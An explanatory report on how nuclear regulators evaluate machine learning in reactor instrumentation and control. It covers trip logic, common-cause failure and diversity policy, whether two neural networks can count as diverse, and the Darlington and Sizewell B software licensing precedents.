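# How nuclear regulators are evaluating machine learning in instrumentation and control

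## What is reactor instrumentation and control, and where could machine learning enter it?

Instrumentation and control (I&C) is the equipment that people and automatic devices use to monitor, adjust and shut down a nuclear reactor. It includes the sensors, the logic that reads them, the signals that move rods, pumps and valves, and the displays in the control room. Most American reactors started up with analog I&C, built from relays and electronic circuits, and their owners have been replacing it with digital equipment piece by piece. Regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have therefore spent decades working out what evidence they need before allowing a computer program to perform safety functions. That question is harder to answer for machine learning, in which a program gets its behavior from data instead of written instructions.

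Reactor designers use several independent instruments even where one would be enough, and they keep the equipment that runs the plant separate from the equipment that shuts it down. The way a common type of reactor manages water pressure illustrates both practices.

### From a pressure sensor to a reactor trip

In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps drive water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid. A tank called the pressurizer, part water and part steam, holds that pressure steady, normally at 2,235 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig). Too much pressure could break the pipes, so if it rises too high, the protection system, the part of I&C that detects dangerous conditions, must trip the reactor, which means dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction.

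The NRC's training text *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual, Section 12.1, Reactor Protection System* describes how a high pressure reading shuts down the reactor. Four pressure transmitters feed four channels, each with its own power supply, cable route and equipment rack. In each channel a bistable, an electronic switch with a preset limit, compares the reading with 2,385 psig. At the limit its output falls to zero, which opens one contact in each of two duplicate logic cabinets, known as trains A and B. Only when at least two of the four channels reach the limit does the logic cut the current to a coil that holds a breaker closed. The breaker then opens, the rod drives lose power, and the rods fall. Each train has its own breaker, and the two are in series, so opening either one cuts power to the rod drives.

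Every step in that chain is triggered by a loss of current, so a failed power supply, which the manual treats as the most likely failure, leaves the system in a safe or at least acceptable state.

Two-out-of-four voting is a compromise between missing a real danger and shutting down needlessly. If each channel independently fails to respond to a real overpressure with probability *p*, the vote fails only when at least three channels fail. The probability of that is 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴, or roughly 4*p*³, which is about four in a million when *p* is one in a hundred. If each channel independently gives a false alarm with probability *q* at a given moment, a needless trip takes at least two false alarms together. The probability of that is about 6*q*², or six in ten thousand when *q* is one in a hundred. With the same error rates, a single channel would miss one real overpressure in a hundred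 and have a one in a hundred chance of a needless trip at any given moment.

The calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. Four channels running the same faulty program could all fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure, and the formula would then make the system look safer than it is.

Voting also lets technicians test the system while the reactor runs. They put one channel into its tripped state, which leaves a one-out-of-three vote among the others. In the newer solid-state cabinets, a semiautomatic tester runs through every combination of tripped and untripped inputs for each function. A two-out-of-four vote has only sixteen combinations, eleven of which should cause a trip.

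### Control, protection, monitoring and displays

The same four transmitters also serve the everyday control system, which is meant to keep the protection system from having to act. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual, Section 10.2, Pressurizer Pressure Control System* lists the nominal pressure at which each piece of equipment responds.

| Pressure (psig) | Response | System |
|---|---|---|
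| 1,807, falling | Emergency cooling water injection starts | Protection |
| 1,865, falling | Reactor trips | Protection |
| 2,210 to 2,250 | Electric heaters raise the pressure as needed | Control |
| 2,235 | Normal operation | Control |
| 2,260 to 2,310 | Valves spray cooler water into the steam | Control |
| 2,335 | Relief valves release steam | Control |
| 2,385, rising | Reactor trips | Protection |

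Isolation amplifiers separate the protection system from the control system. Each amplifier passes a copy of the pressure signal to the control system and stops a short circuit or stray voltage there from reaching the protection system. Signals travel only in that direction. If an operator changes the target pressure on the controller, the heaters and sprays follow the new target, but the trip limits stay the same. A bad controller can therefore upset the plant, but it cannot change the point at which the reactor shuts down.

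A relief valve that opens by accident amounts to a small leak in the reactor's cooling system, so the designers added an interlock that prevents the valve from opening automatically unless a second, independent transmitter also reads at least 2,335 psig.

Monitoring equipment records plant conditions and warns operators but does not operate any machinery. One plant's safety report, published by the NRC, lists the process computer and radiation monitors as monitoring systems, separate from the reactor protection system. Operators see this information on displays, and a misleading display can do as much damage as a faulty valve. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a panel light showed that the command to close a relief valve had been sent, but the valve had stuck open, and the operators did not realize it for more than two hours.

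### Safety classes, the licensing basis and who decides

How much evidence a regulator wants depends on what the equipment is for. In the United States the strictest class is "safety-related", which covers equipment that must work in a design-basis accident, meaning one that designers must show the plant can survive. This class includes the trip bistables, and also the isolation amplifiers because the manual counts them as part of the protection system. It usually excludes ordinary controls such as the pressurizer heaters. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory report *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) describes three labels: nonsafety, important to safety, and safety-related. Regulators can grade equipment more finely by its effect on risk measures such as the estimated frequency of core damage. Other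 countries classify equipment differently.

A plant's licensing basis is the set of requirements, analyses and commitments under which it may run. Each plant's safety analysis report sets operating limits, which the plant writes into its technical specifications, and the NRC attaches those specifications to the operating license. The specifications also cover testing, so even a small change in how a plant checks its instruments can become a licensing matter. At Vogtle 3 and 4, two new reactors in Georgia, the plant eliminated around 100 periodic tests and saved thousands of staff hours a year by relying on self-checks built into its digital safety equipment, according to Ohlson and Olandersson (2025), in *Trends in Nuclear Instrumentation and Control Systems 2025*, a conference report by two engineers from Swedish nuclear plants. Those self-checks are conventional software. A machine learning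 model that judged equipment health well enough to replace tests would offer similar savings, and the plant would have to justify relying on it in a similar way.

National regulators, such as the NRC in the United States, the Office for Nuclear Regulation in Britain and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission in Canada, decide whether a plant may run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards and advice but does not issue licenses. Its guides are still influential, particularly with companies that want to sell one design in several countries. At the 2025 conference that Ohlson and Olandersson covered, Nicole Holmes of the reactor vendor GE Vernova Hitachi said the company now designs for the world market and looks closely at the IAEA's framework as well as the NRC's. In the summer of 2026, the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its reactor licensing rules, as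 Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Five places for a learned model

There are roughly five positions in which a learned model could sit, and the harm from a mistake grows from one to the next.

The mildest use of machine learning is offline analysis, in which a model processes records, designs or documents and a person reads the result before anything at the plant changes. Errors still matter, but there is usually time to catch them.

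In equipment monitoring, the model uses live or recent sensor data to estimate the condition of a pump, a valve or an instrument. Muhlheim and colleagues include "virtual sensors" among the possible uses. These estimate a quantity from other measurements where no instrument is available or where one has become doubtful. A missed warning could leave a worn part in service. This risk rises sharply if the plant drops a periodic test because the model rates the part as healthy, since nobody is then checking the part independently.

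Machine learning could also advise operators. Muhlheim and colleagues give the example of a system that uses plant signals during a disturbance to predict which type of transient is under way. The operator still acts, but possibly on a wrong diagnosis and in a hurry. At the 2025 conference, Zeth duBois of the University of Idaho presented a variant in which the control system monitors the operators and signals when its assessment differs from theirs, much as a modern car nudges the steering wheel. The operators can override it. Many people at those sessions thought that keeping a human in the loop was the only acceptable arrangement for existing plants in the near future.

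In the control position, the model itself moves rods, heaters or valves. The protection system still backs it up, so a poor controller mainly causes more disturbances and more trips. A control system described as "autonomous" does not necessarily use machine learning. Ohlson and Olandersson remark that the word is sometimes just a buzzword for "control system", and the pressurizer controller has been automatic for decades with nothing learned in it. Patel (2026) reported in September, in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, that engineers at Purdue University had changed a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States, but this does not in itself imply a learned controller.

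The last place machine learning could enter is protection, where a model would decide, or help decide, whether to trip the reactor or start emergency cooling. According to the NRC's training manual, failures of the protection system contribute only 6.3% to the accident sequences leading to core damage in the risk study of the Surry plant, and 1.3% at Sequoyah. But if the system is assumed to have failed, the estimated risk rises by a factor of 1,300 at Surry and 450 at Sequoyah. The contribution is small because the system is so reliable, and any replacement would have to be about as reliable to keep it small.

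This ordering is based on the consequences of an error. The NRC also has a scale for autonomy, meaning how much of the decision-making is automated, and a model can rank high on one and low on the other. A fully automatic model that sorts maintenance reports is less worrying than an advisory one used to identify which emergency operators are facing.

### Where plants use models in late 2026

Most of the activity is in low-risk uses, and much of it is document search. Nuclear plants generate a great deal of paperwork, and a wrong or missing record can delay a repair. Diablo Canyon in California was the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Its tool, from the startup Atomic Canyon, converts scanned pages to text and retrieves relevant passages, and is meant to cut searches from hours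 to seconds, according to the American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*.

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the whole US fleet, after a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. It developed the tool with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that one assistant uses regulatory guides and industry standards to answer questions, and another finds past events at other plants. A troubleshooting assistant was due to enter a pilot later in the year.

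Nearly all 94 US reactors were offered the chance to bring AI into their operations during 2026, and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The same article stresses that the language models in NIVA and in the products of a competitor, Nuclearn, report to humans and are kept well away from plant operations. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) reports that Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, expects people to remain involved in plant operation for a very long time. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator firm GSE Solutions are also building AI into operator training simulators.

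Equipment monitoring is the other established use, and it is harder to implement. In 2025, Ohlson and Olandersson heard several accounts of predictive maintenance. The projects generally covered one system in a plant and still took a great deal of work, and the engineers concluded that "there are no plug and play solutions". In 2023, Muhlheim and colleagues found that all plant use of AI focused on nonsafety applications.

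The boundary between offline tools and safety-related equipment can be blurry. Atomic Canyon connects its in-plant product to a station's own procedures, maintenance history and licensing basis. If such a tool returned an outdated trip limit and a technician used it to calibrate all four pressure channels, an offline assistant would have caused a fault in safety-related equipment. Existing checks on calibration work should catch the error, but the example shows that how people use a model's output matters as well as where the model is installed.

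### What sets a learned model apart

Conventional safety software starts from a specification. The one for the pressure trip is about as simple as a specification can be: trip at or above 2,385 psig. Reviewers can check whether the program matches the specification and whether the specification is right. John Weglian of the Electric Power Research Institute argued at the 2025 conference that software does not fail, because it does what its instructions tell it to do. On this view, a fault is a mistake in the implementation or the specification, and either way reviewers have a document in which to look for it.

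A learned model usually has no complete specification, and engineers often choose such a model because they cannot write one. Nobody can state an exact rule for recognizing a failing pump bearing from sensor readings, so engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Engineers can specify the task and the error rate they will tolerate, but they cannot trace each internal number back to a requirement the way a reviewer can trace lines of code.

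A two-out-of-four vote has only sixteen input combinations, so all of them can be tested quickly. A machine learning model that reads 40 sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has more than 10¹⁴⁴ possible inputs, which is too many to test. Large conventional programs also have too many inputs to test exhaustively, but their reviewers can reason from the specification and the structure of the code.

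The model therefore learns from data much of what a specification used to define. Plants have decades of records of normal operation but very few of serious accidents. Developers who want accident examples mostly have to take them from simulators, and the model then learns the simulator's errors too.

A model still produces an answer when its input is outside the range of its training data, often with no sign that anything is wrong. The bistable responds the same way at 3,000 psig as at 2,386. A neural network trained on pressures up to 2,400 psig might or might not respond sensibly at 3,000, and its performance on familiar data does not show whether it will.

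Plant conditions also change over time. Fuel burns up over an operating cycle, sensors age, and maintenance crews replace pumps with slightly different ones, so a model can become less accurate after installation even if the model itself stays the same. Plants handle drift in instruments by calibrating them against a known reference. But for a model that predicts the remaining life of a bearing, the true value may not be available until the bearing fails or someone takes it apart.

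Retraining on newer data is the obvious remedy for drift, but it produces a different model. The new version may do better on average and worse on some case that the old one handled, so the old test results are no longer enough to show that it works. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model. A frozen network can give the same output for the same input, like any other program, and it fits more easily into a licensing basis that assumes equipment stays as the regulator reviewed it. But freezing doesn't address drift, so the plant still has to decide when the model has become too old to trust.

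## How do diversity and defense-in-depth rules guard against a shared fault?

Two-out-of-four voting does little against a common-cause failure (CCF), in which one fault defeats several channels together. American regulators wrote their CCF rules for relays and then for digital computers, and the rules would also apply to a learned model in a protection system. They rely on diversity, which means doing the same safety job by different means, and on defense-in-depth, which means having further layers of protection behind the one that failed. In the usual analysis, the applicant assumes the shared fault exists and shows that the plant survives it.

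### What a small shared fraction does to the vote

Suppose each of four channels fails to respond to a real overpressure with probability *p* = 0.001. If they fail independently, the vote fails with a probability of roughly 4*p*³, or four in a billion. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four at once. Engineers usually write this fraction as β. The shared failures alone contribute

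β*p* = 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000, which is 2,500 times worse.

Adding channels would not help, because the shared part would stay at one in 100,000. A fifth channel, with two still needed for a trip, would cut only the independent part, to about five in a trillion. More reliable channels would help only in proportion, since halving *p* halves the shared part. With four channels, the two parts would be equal only if β fell to 4*p*², or four in a million.

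A second system that the shared cause does not affect greatly reduces the chance of total failure, even if that system is mediocre. A backup that independently fails one time in a hundred lowers the overall failure probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten million.

Software makes β hard to keep small. In *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Preckshot writes that designers of analog equipment could usually assume a shared failure would come from something slow, such as corrosion or premature wear. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, write that shared hardware failures are often spread out in time, so technicians have a chance to find the first bad part before the others fail. When four channels run copies of the same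 program, any defect in one copy is in all four from the first day. If all four receive the input that triggers it, they fail together, so β for this kind of fault is close to one.

### From the 1971 criteria to the four points

Regulators worried about shared failures before they had to consider software. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures, according to the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the current guidance for staff who review these analyses. In 1971 the commission issued its General Design Criteria, acknowledging in the introduction that they were incomplete and telling applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements".

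Criterion 22 requires designers to use techniques "such as functional diversity or diversity in component design" to the extent practical to prevent loss of the protection function. Criterion 24 limits the connections between protection and control systems, for example through the isolation amplifiers between them.

The NRC staff first worked out a method for assessing shared failures in digital equipment in a 1979 report, NUREG-0493, on a Westinghouse design called RESAR-414. They asked whether the control, trip and emergency cooling functions were separate and diverse enough that a shared failure would not lead to unacceptable consequences. Preckshot says they took this approach because considering every way a shared failure might happen would have been an impossible amount of work. Later analysts adapted the method to four more reactor designs between 1991 and 1993.

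That experience fed into a formal policy. In April 1993 the staff sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-93-087, and in July the Commission replied with a staff requirements memorandum that approved four points, with changes:

1. The applicant assesses the defense-in-depth and diversity of the proposed system.
2. The applicant analyzes each postulated shared failure together with each event in the plant's accident analysis, using best-estimate (realistic) methods.
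3. If the shared failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform the same function or a different one that does the job. The applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to affect it.
4. The main control room has displays and manual controls, independent of the safety computers, for the most important safety functions.

The Commission made the policy less strict than the staff had proposed. It classed these failures as "beyond design basis", meaning too unlikely to require the full conservatism of an ordinary accident analysis, and therefore allowed realistic assumptions. It also removed "safety-grade" from the fourth point, since the third already allowed ordinary equipment as the backup. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter on *SECY-22-0076* (2022), the Commission also reduced the staff's detailed requirements, such as hardwired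 controls, to general guidance for case-by-case use.

### A D3 assessment, step by step

The policy calls for a defense-in-depth and diversity (D3) assessment. Suppose a plant replaces its four analog pressure bistables with four identical computers.

The first step is to decide how much analysis the equipment needs. The NRC's current position requires a detailed assessment for systems of high safety significance, such as the reactor trip system. A control room chiller is also safety-related but needs less analysis, because operators have other ways to manage the temperature and can shut the plant down if necessary. A minor system connected to an important one must meet the important system's standard.

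The analyst then divides the design into blocks. A block is the smallest piece of equipment whose internal failures will not credibly spread to others, such as one computer. Preckshot treats two programs in the same machine as one block unless one physically cannot make the other fail. Relying on an operating system to keep them apart is not enough.

Next, the analyst assumes that the same block fails in all four channels at once, without having to identify the bug. The analyst treats any output from a block that contains software as possible, whatever the input, and picks the most harmful one. The analysis does not rely on the usual fail-safe features. It assumes that a module that should cut the current to trip the reactor keeps it on, and that a watchdog timer meant to catch a frozen processor detects nothing. The analyst can rely on self-diagnostics only for malfunctions that their designers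 anticipated, but can assume that blocks diverse from the failed one still work.

The analyst combines this failure with each event in the plant's accident analysis separately. For example, the turbine might stop, so that the steam generators remove less heat and the pressure rises, while the four computers still indicate normal conditions. The analyst then calculates what happens next using realistic starting values for power, temperature, pressure and flow, rather than the pessimistic values used in an ordinary accident analysis.

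In this example, several things might still protect the plant. The control system sprays water into the pressurizer and opens the relief valves, as usual. Another measurement may trip the reactor if its signal does not pass through the failed computers. Plants also have separate equipment for when an expected disturbance occurs and the rods do not drop. The operators can trip the reactor by hand if their switch connects downstream of the computers and they have time to understand what is happening.

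The results have to meet limits that depend on how common the event is:

| Event occurring together with the CCF | Radiation release | Barriers that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at least once in the plant's life, such as loss of the turbine | No more than 10% of the regulatory dose guideline | Reactor coolant boundary |
| Postulated accident, such as a large pipe break | No more than the dose guideline | Reactor coolant boundary and containment |

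If the calculated results stay within these limits, the applicant can accept the shared failure as it is. If not, the applicant needs a diverse means of protection, which can be existing equipment, a new system or an operator action that tests have shown to be feasible and reliable. Since 2023, applicants have also had a third option, which is to use risk estimates.

A shared fault can also start equipment when it isn't needed. The NRC counts this as an initiating event, so the analyst does not assume a separate accident at the same time. A partial failure can be worse than a total one. If half of the emergency cooling starts but the display shows that all of it did, operators may take longer to work out what is wrong than if none had started.

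An applicant can skip much of this by showing that the shared fault cannot occur. It can do so through diversity within the system, or by testing every combination of inputs, every sequence of inputs and every executable path through the logic. A two-out-of-four vote, which has sixteen input combinations, could be tested this thoroughly, but a neural network that reads 40 sensors could not, and neither could most ordinary programs.

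### What counts as diverse

Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each by how much they help.

| Kind | Strongest form | Weakest form |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Same technology, components arranged differently |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of the same design |
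| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | The same quantity read by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program architecture | Different programming languages |

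Some forms of diversity are weaker than they seem. Two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. In relay systems, engineers once claimed diversity between a circuit that trips when current is applied and one that trips when current is lost. Preckshot points out that in software this difference takes one extra instruction, which hardly makes two programs diverse. Using an inexperienced outside company would add human diversity but might also introduce beginners' mistakes.

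No formula determines from the list of diversity types whether two systems are diverse enough. An analog backup to a digital system easily qualifies. Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers would qualify if they also had some software diversity, or some functional and signal diversity. If one developer built both on similar hardware, Preckshot would probably want different software as well as different functions or signals. Diversity doesn't help unless the systems are also independent, because if two different systems can cause each other to fail, the analyst has to assume that they fail together.

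A later NRC report, NUREG/CR-7007, proposed a way to score a system's diversity numerically. The NRC warns that nobody has benchmarked this method, so it should not be the sole basis for claiming that a system is diverse enough. The beta calculation needs a number for how much two systems share, and the scoring method has not been shown to provide that number reliably.

The staff also wrote that they do not treat Preckshot's method as review guidance. Responding to a comment on the current position in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, they said the method suited the designs of its time, but some of its constraints may not suit future ones. Preckshot's rankings are therefore a reasonable starting point for an argument, but a reviewer is free to reject the result.

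### Does the policy ask too much?

The US nuclear industry has objected for years to the 1993 policy on digital common cause failure. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), a white paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organization, gives the fullest statement of this objection. Campbell argues that the policy makes applicants assume a digital common cause failure will happen and then accepts only diversity as a remedy, while quality assurance, testing and maintenance are enough for other equipment.

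According to the white paper, the policy was motivated by concerns about a lack of experience with digital equipment and a lack of standards for it, and thirty years of use in aviation, cars, chemical plants and defense have dealt with both. One utility reported that digital upgrades to feedwater and turbine controls cut the associated reactor trips by 74% to 95%. This is good evidence that modern digital controls are reliable in constant use, but weaker evidence about protection systems, which wait for years and then have to work in rare conditions. It provides almost no information about β.

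Campbell's better argument is that diversity itself has limits. Research on nuclear plant events found that errors in system requirements were the leading contributor. If the main system and its backup are built to the same wrong requirement, both will be wrong, however different their code, and both will still pass their tests. A backup also adds equipment, cost and complexity, and aviation specialists have linked the complexity of diverse systems to accidents.

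The white paper recommends hazard analysis, a systematic search of the design for unsafe behavior, as a complement to diversity. Researchers gave engineering teams digital designs without disclosing their known defects, and the teams found the defects. This shows that hazard analysis can catch errors that diversity misses, but not how many errors such teams overlook. A regulator would need to know that before letting the technique replace a backup.

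The NRC staff accepted part of the case. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076; Dorman, 2022) proposed letting applicants use risk estimates to show that a diverse automatic backup is unnecessary. But the staff would not accept a claim that good design had made the common-cause failure itself improbable, because there is too little experience to estimate that probability. The Advisory Committee called the approach reasonable. It also listed kinds of shared failure that software introduces, such as a processor that locks up silently, and emphasized manual backups that do not depend on software.

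In May 2023 the Commission approved the proposal and loosened it further. The staff had declined to apply risk information to the fourth point, on control-room displays and manual controls, because a common-cause failure could leave operators unable to act without those displays and controls. The commissioners' edits, which appear in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, let an applicant use risk information to choose the critical safety functions, or propose a different approach to the fourth point if the design is equally safe. The staff then rewrote the review guidance, which the NRC issued in May 2024 as Revision 9 of the position.

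Under the new route, the applicant usually sets the probability of the CCF to one in the plant's risk model and checks how much the estimated risk rises. If the CCF adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage, and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity, it is not risk significant, and standard design and testing practices are enough. Otherwise, the applicant must justify its other measures, with more thorough justification for higher risk. If it cannot justify them, it must provide a diverse means.

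These thresholds are very hard to meet for a whole protection system. In the Surry risk study, assuming that the protection system had failed multiplied the estimated risk by 1,300. With that multiplier, the increase would stay under one in a million per year only if the plant's ordinary core damage frequency were below about one in a billion per year. Typical estimates for operating plants are thousands of times higher. The risk-based approach should help more with narrower functions, or at plants whose existing backups cover most of the loss.

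All 35 comments on the draft came from the Nuclear Energy Institute, according to the NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024). The institute objected that setting the probability to one, on top of other conservative assumptions, could skew the results. NRC staff replied that the available data do not support a best estimate, though reviewers may accept a conservative value below one if the applicant justifies it.

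Another comment concerned applicants who rely on something other than diversity or testing. The draft said someone should independently confirm that their hazard analysis is "correct and complete", and the institute replied that no accident analysis meets that standard. The staff changed the wording to "sufficiently correct and complete" but kept the principle. They wrote that nobody can ensure a design is free of shared faults, so an applicant who gives up some diversity has to provide confidence in some other way.

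The staff refused to exempt equipment that is not safety-related. They also refused to promise that one-way data links never need analysis, because bad information sent over such a link can still do harm. They did add the institute's example of a watchdog timer that is independent of the system's software and puts the equipment into its safe state.

One reviewer wanted the guidance to cover more. Annotating a draft of NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2020), the reviewer complained that it concentrated on software defects and argued that shared processors and networks can also spread a single random hardware failure to many functions, which is much more likely. The current version covers latent defects in hardware as well as software, but leaves single random failures to other guidance.

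The industry is right that a backup built to the same requirements gives less protection than it seems to. The staff are right that a probability nobody can estimate should not be assumed to be small. They disagree mostly about who bears the burden of that uncertainty. Until the probability can be estimated, assuming the worst is a reasonable rule for a reactor trip, and the risk route keeps that rule from being applied everywhere.

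### Would two neural networks count as diverse?

Neither the policy nor the current position mentions neural networks, but their test is easy to apply to them. A diverse means must be unlikely to suffer the same CCF as the system it backs up, and the applicant must document why. If a plant proposed one network to decide when to trip the reactor and a second network as its backup, the applicant would have to document why the second is unlikely to suffer the same CCF as the first.

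If two models have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random starting values, the case that they are diverse is weak. Their weights will differ, much as the code differs between two versions of one product. The applicant would have to show that this difference makes the models fail under different plant conditions, and there is no strong reason to expect that it does.

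Different algorithms and program architecture are at the top of Preckshot's list for software, but a second network with a different architecture would still share the first one's training data. Those data largely take the place of a specification, so Campbell's point about requirements applies to them too. If the training records contain no slow leak with a stuck level sensor, neither network has learned to recognize one. A draft of NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2015) noted that some so-called software errors are really errors in the requirements, which fail to represent the actual process. A gap in the training data is the same kind of error, but it is harder to spot because no document contains a wrong sentence for a reviewer to find.

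A shared simulator may be the most serious problem, because developers have few real accidents to train networks on. If the simulator makes pressure fall too slowly after a small pipe break, both networks will learn the wrong pressure curve, and tests on the same simulator will show both performing well.

The current position has a criterion that seems to cover this, although it was probably written with compilers and test equipment in mind. An applicant who claims diversity within a digital system must show that the diverse parts do not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both. On a plain reading, those tools include a simulator that produced the training data for both networks, or a pretrained model from which both were adapted.

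The classic evidence on how many faults two separately built networks would share comes from conventional programs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile, without consulting each other. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs.

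Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some of the programmers had made the same mistake, comparing the cosines of two angles as if that were the same as comparing the angles.

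The experiment was limited to student programmers and one problem, and Preckshot, who cites it, calls the data "very sparse". The experiment shows that multiplying the two versions' failure probabilities together underestimates the chance that both fail, but not that a second version is useless.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the reason a year earlier with a mathematical model of separately written programs. Some inputs are harder than others for all developers. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure probability *p*, but the probability that two programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals *p*² plus the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, so the probability that both programs fail is greater than *p*².

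Suppose two networks each fail on 1% of plant conditions. If all conditions are equally hard, both fail on one condition in 10,000. If instead all the failures come from a difficult 2% of conditions, where each network has a 50% chance of failing, both fail on one in 200. That is fifty times as often, even though each network's own failure rate is still 1%. For a reactor, the difficult conditions would probably be the rare accidents that the protection system exists for.

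More recent measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random errors would match one time in three. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) corrected for the higher agreement expected between accurate models and also found that mistakes grew more alike as models became more capable.

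These figures do not transfer directly to a reactor. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, while a trip network would read a few dozen signals. A trip decision also has only two possible answers, so two networks that are both wrong always agree. The 60% figure does not measure how often two models are wrong about the same event, which is what matters here. Still, the studies undermine the assumption that a different vendor and a different architecture are enough to make two learned models fail separately.

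An applicant that still wants to use two networks would do best to start with the top entries in Preckshot's other rows. One network could read pressure and temperature while the other reads neutron flux. Separate teams could develop them with separate simulators and, where possible, check both against real plant records. The applicant could then run both networks on the same simulated accidents and compare how often both miss an accident with the product of their individual miss rates, which is the rate expected if their errors were independent. This test would not reveal errors in the simulator used to run it.

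A much easier way to satisfy the rule is to back up the network with a system that does not use machine learning, such as a fixed-limit analog trip. The trip uses different technology and needs no training data, so a gap in the network's data cannot affect it. The two must still not share sensors, because a bad batch of pressure transmitters would give both false readings.

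## What did regulators require before software was allowed to protect a reactor?

Diversity limits the damage when protection software fails, but regulators have also wanted evidence that the software will work. Since the late 1980s they have decided case by case how much evidence is enough. Early cases were Darlington in Canada and Sizewell B in Britain. In all the cases below, engineers wrote the programs from a specification, so they are precedents only for conventional software.

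### Darlington: checking the code against tables

Darlington, a four-reactor station east of Toronto, has two separate shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The owner, Ontario Hydro, used computers to control both, with a separately written program for each.

The programs were small, and Ontario Hydro had tested them at length. Canada's regulator at the time, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was still not convinced that they were right, and it brought in the computer scientist David Parnas as a consultant. One problem was that the requirements were in ordinary English. In *Assessment of Safety-Critical Software in Nuclear Power Plants* (1991), Parnas, Asmis and Madey gave the example of a computer that must stop some pumps if the water in a tank stays above 100 meters for more than four seconds. Because the surface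 has waves, a programmer has to decide whether "stays above" refers to the average reading over the four seconds or the lowest one. The lowest is the literal meaning, but with big enough waves, a program that used it would let the tank become dangerously full while the pumps kept running.

To resolve this, the board had the requirements rewritten as tables that gave the exact output for every combination of conditions. A second group worked backward from the finished code and made tables of what each piece did. A third group then showed that the two sets of tables matched, and auditors checked their work. The process delayed the operating license while interest accumulated on a finished plant that could not yet sell electricity.

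The board eventually let the first unit start, but it accepted the software only temporarily because later engineers would find it too hard to change safely. Ontario Hydro spent much of the 1990s on a replacement, this time writing the tables before the code.

The Darlington method gives strong evidence that a program meets the requirements in its tables. It gives weaker evidence that those requirements are correct, though a nuclear engineer can at least read them and object. A neural network has no written rule behind it, so the first set of tables would be empty.

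### Sizewell B and the British two-part argument

Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor on the English coast that started up in 1995, posed a harder problem because its program was far larger. Westinghouse supplied the primary protection system, which had on the order of 100,000 lines of code, too many to check by hand with tables.

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British regulator, had no agreed way to calculate the reliability of a reactor protection program from its design. It instead asked for an argument with two parts, which two of its inspectors, Hunns and Wainwright, set out in *Software-Based Protection for Sizewell B* (1991). Its successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, still asks for a two-part argument.

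The first part is excellence of production. The supplier has to show that it followed demanding standards at every stage, from the specification to the installed system, under a working quality assurance program, and that it tested every function. If reviewers find a weakness in that process, the applicant must add measures that address that weakness. For instance, a better-organized document archive cannot make up for poor unit tests.

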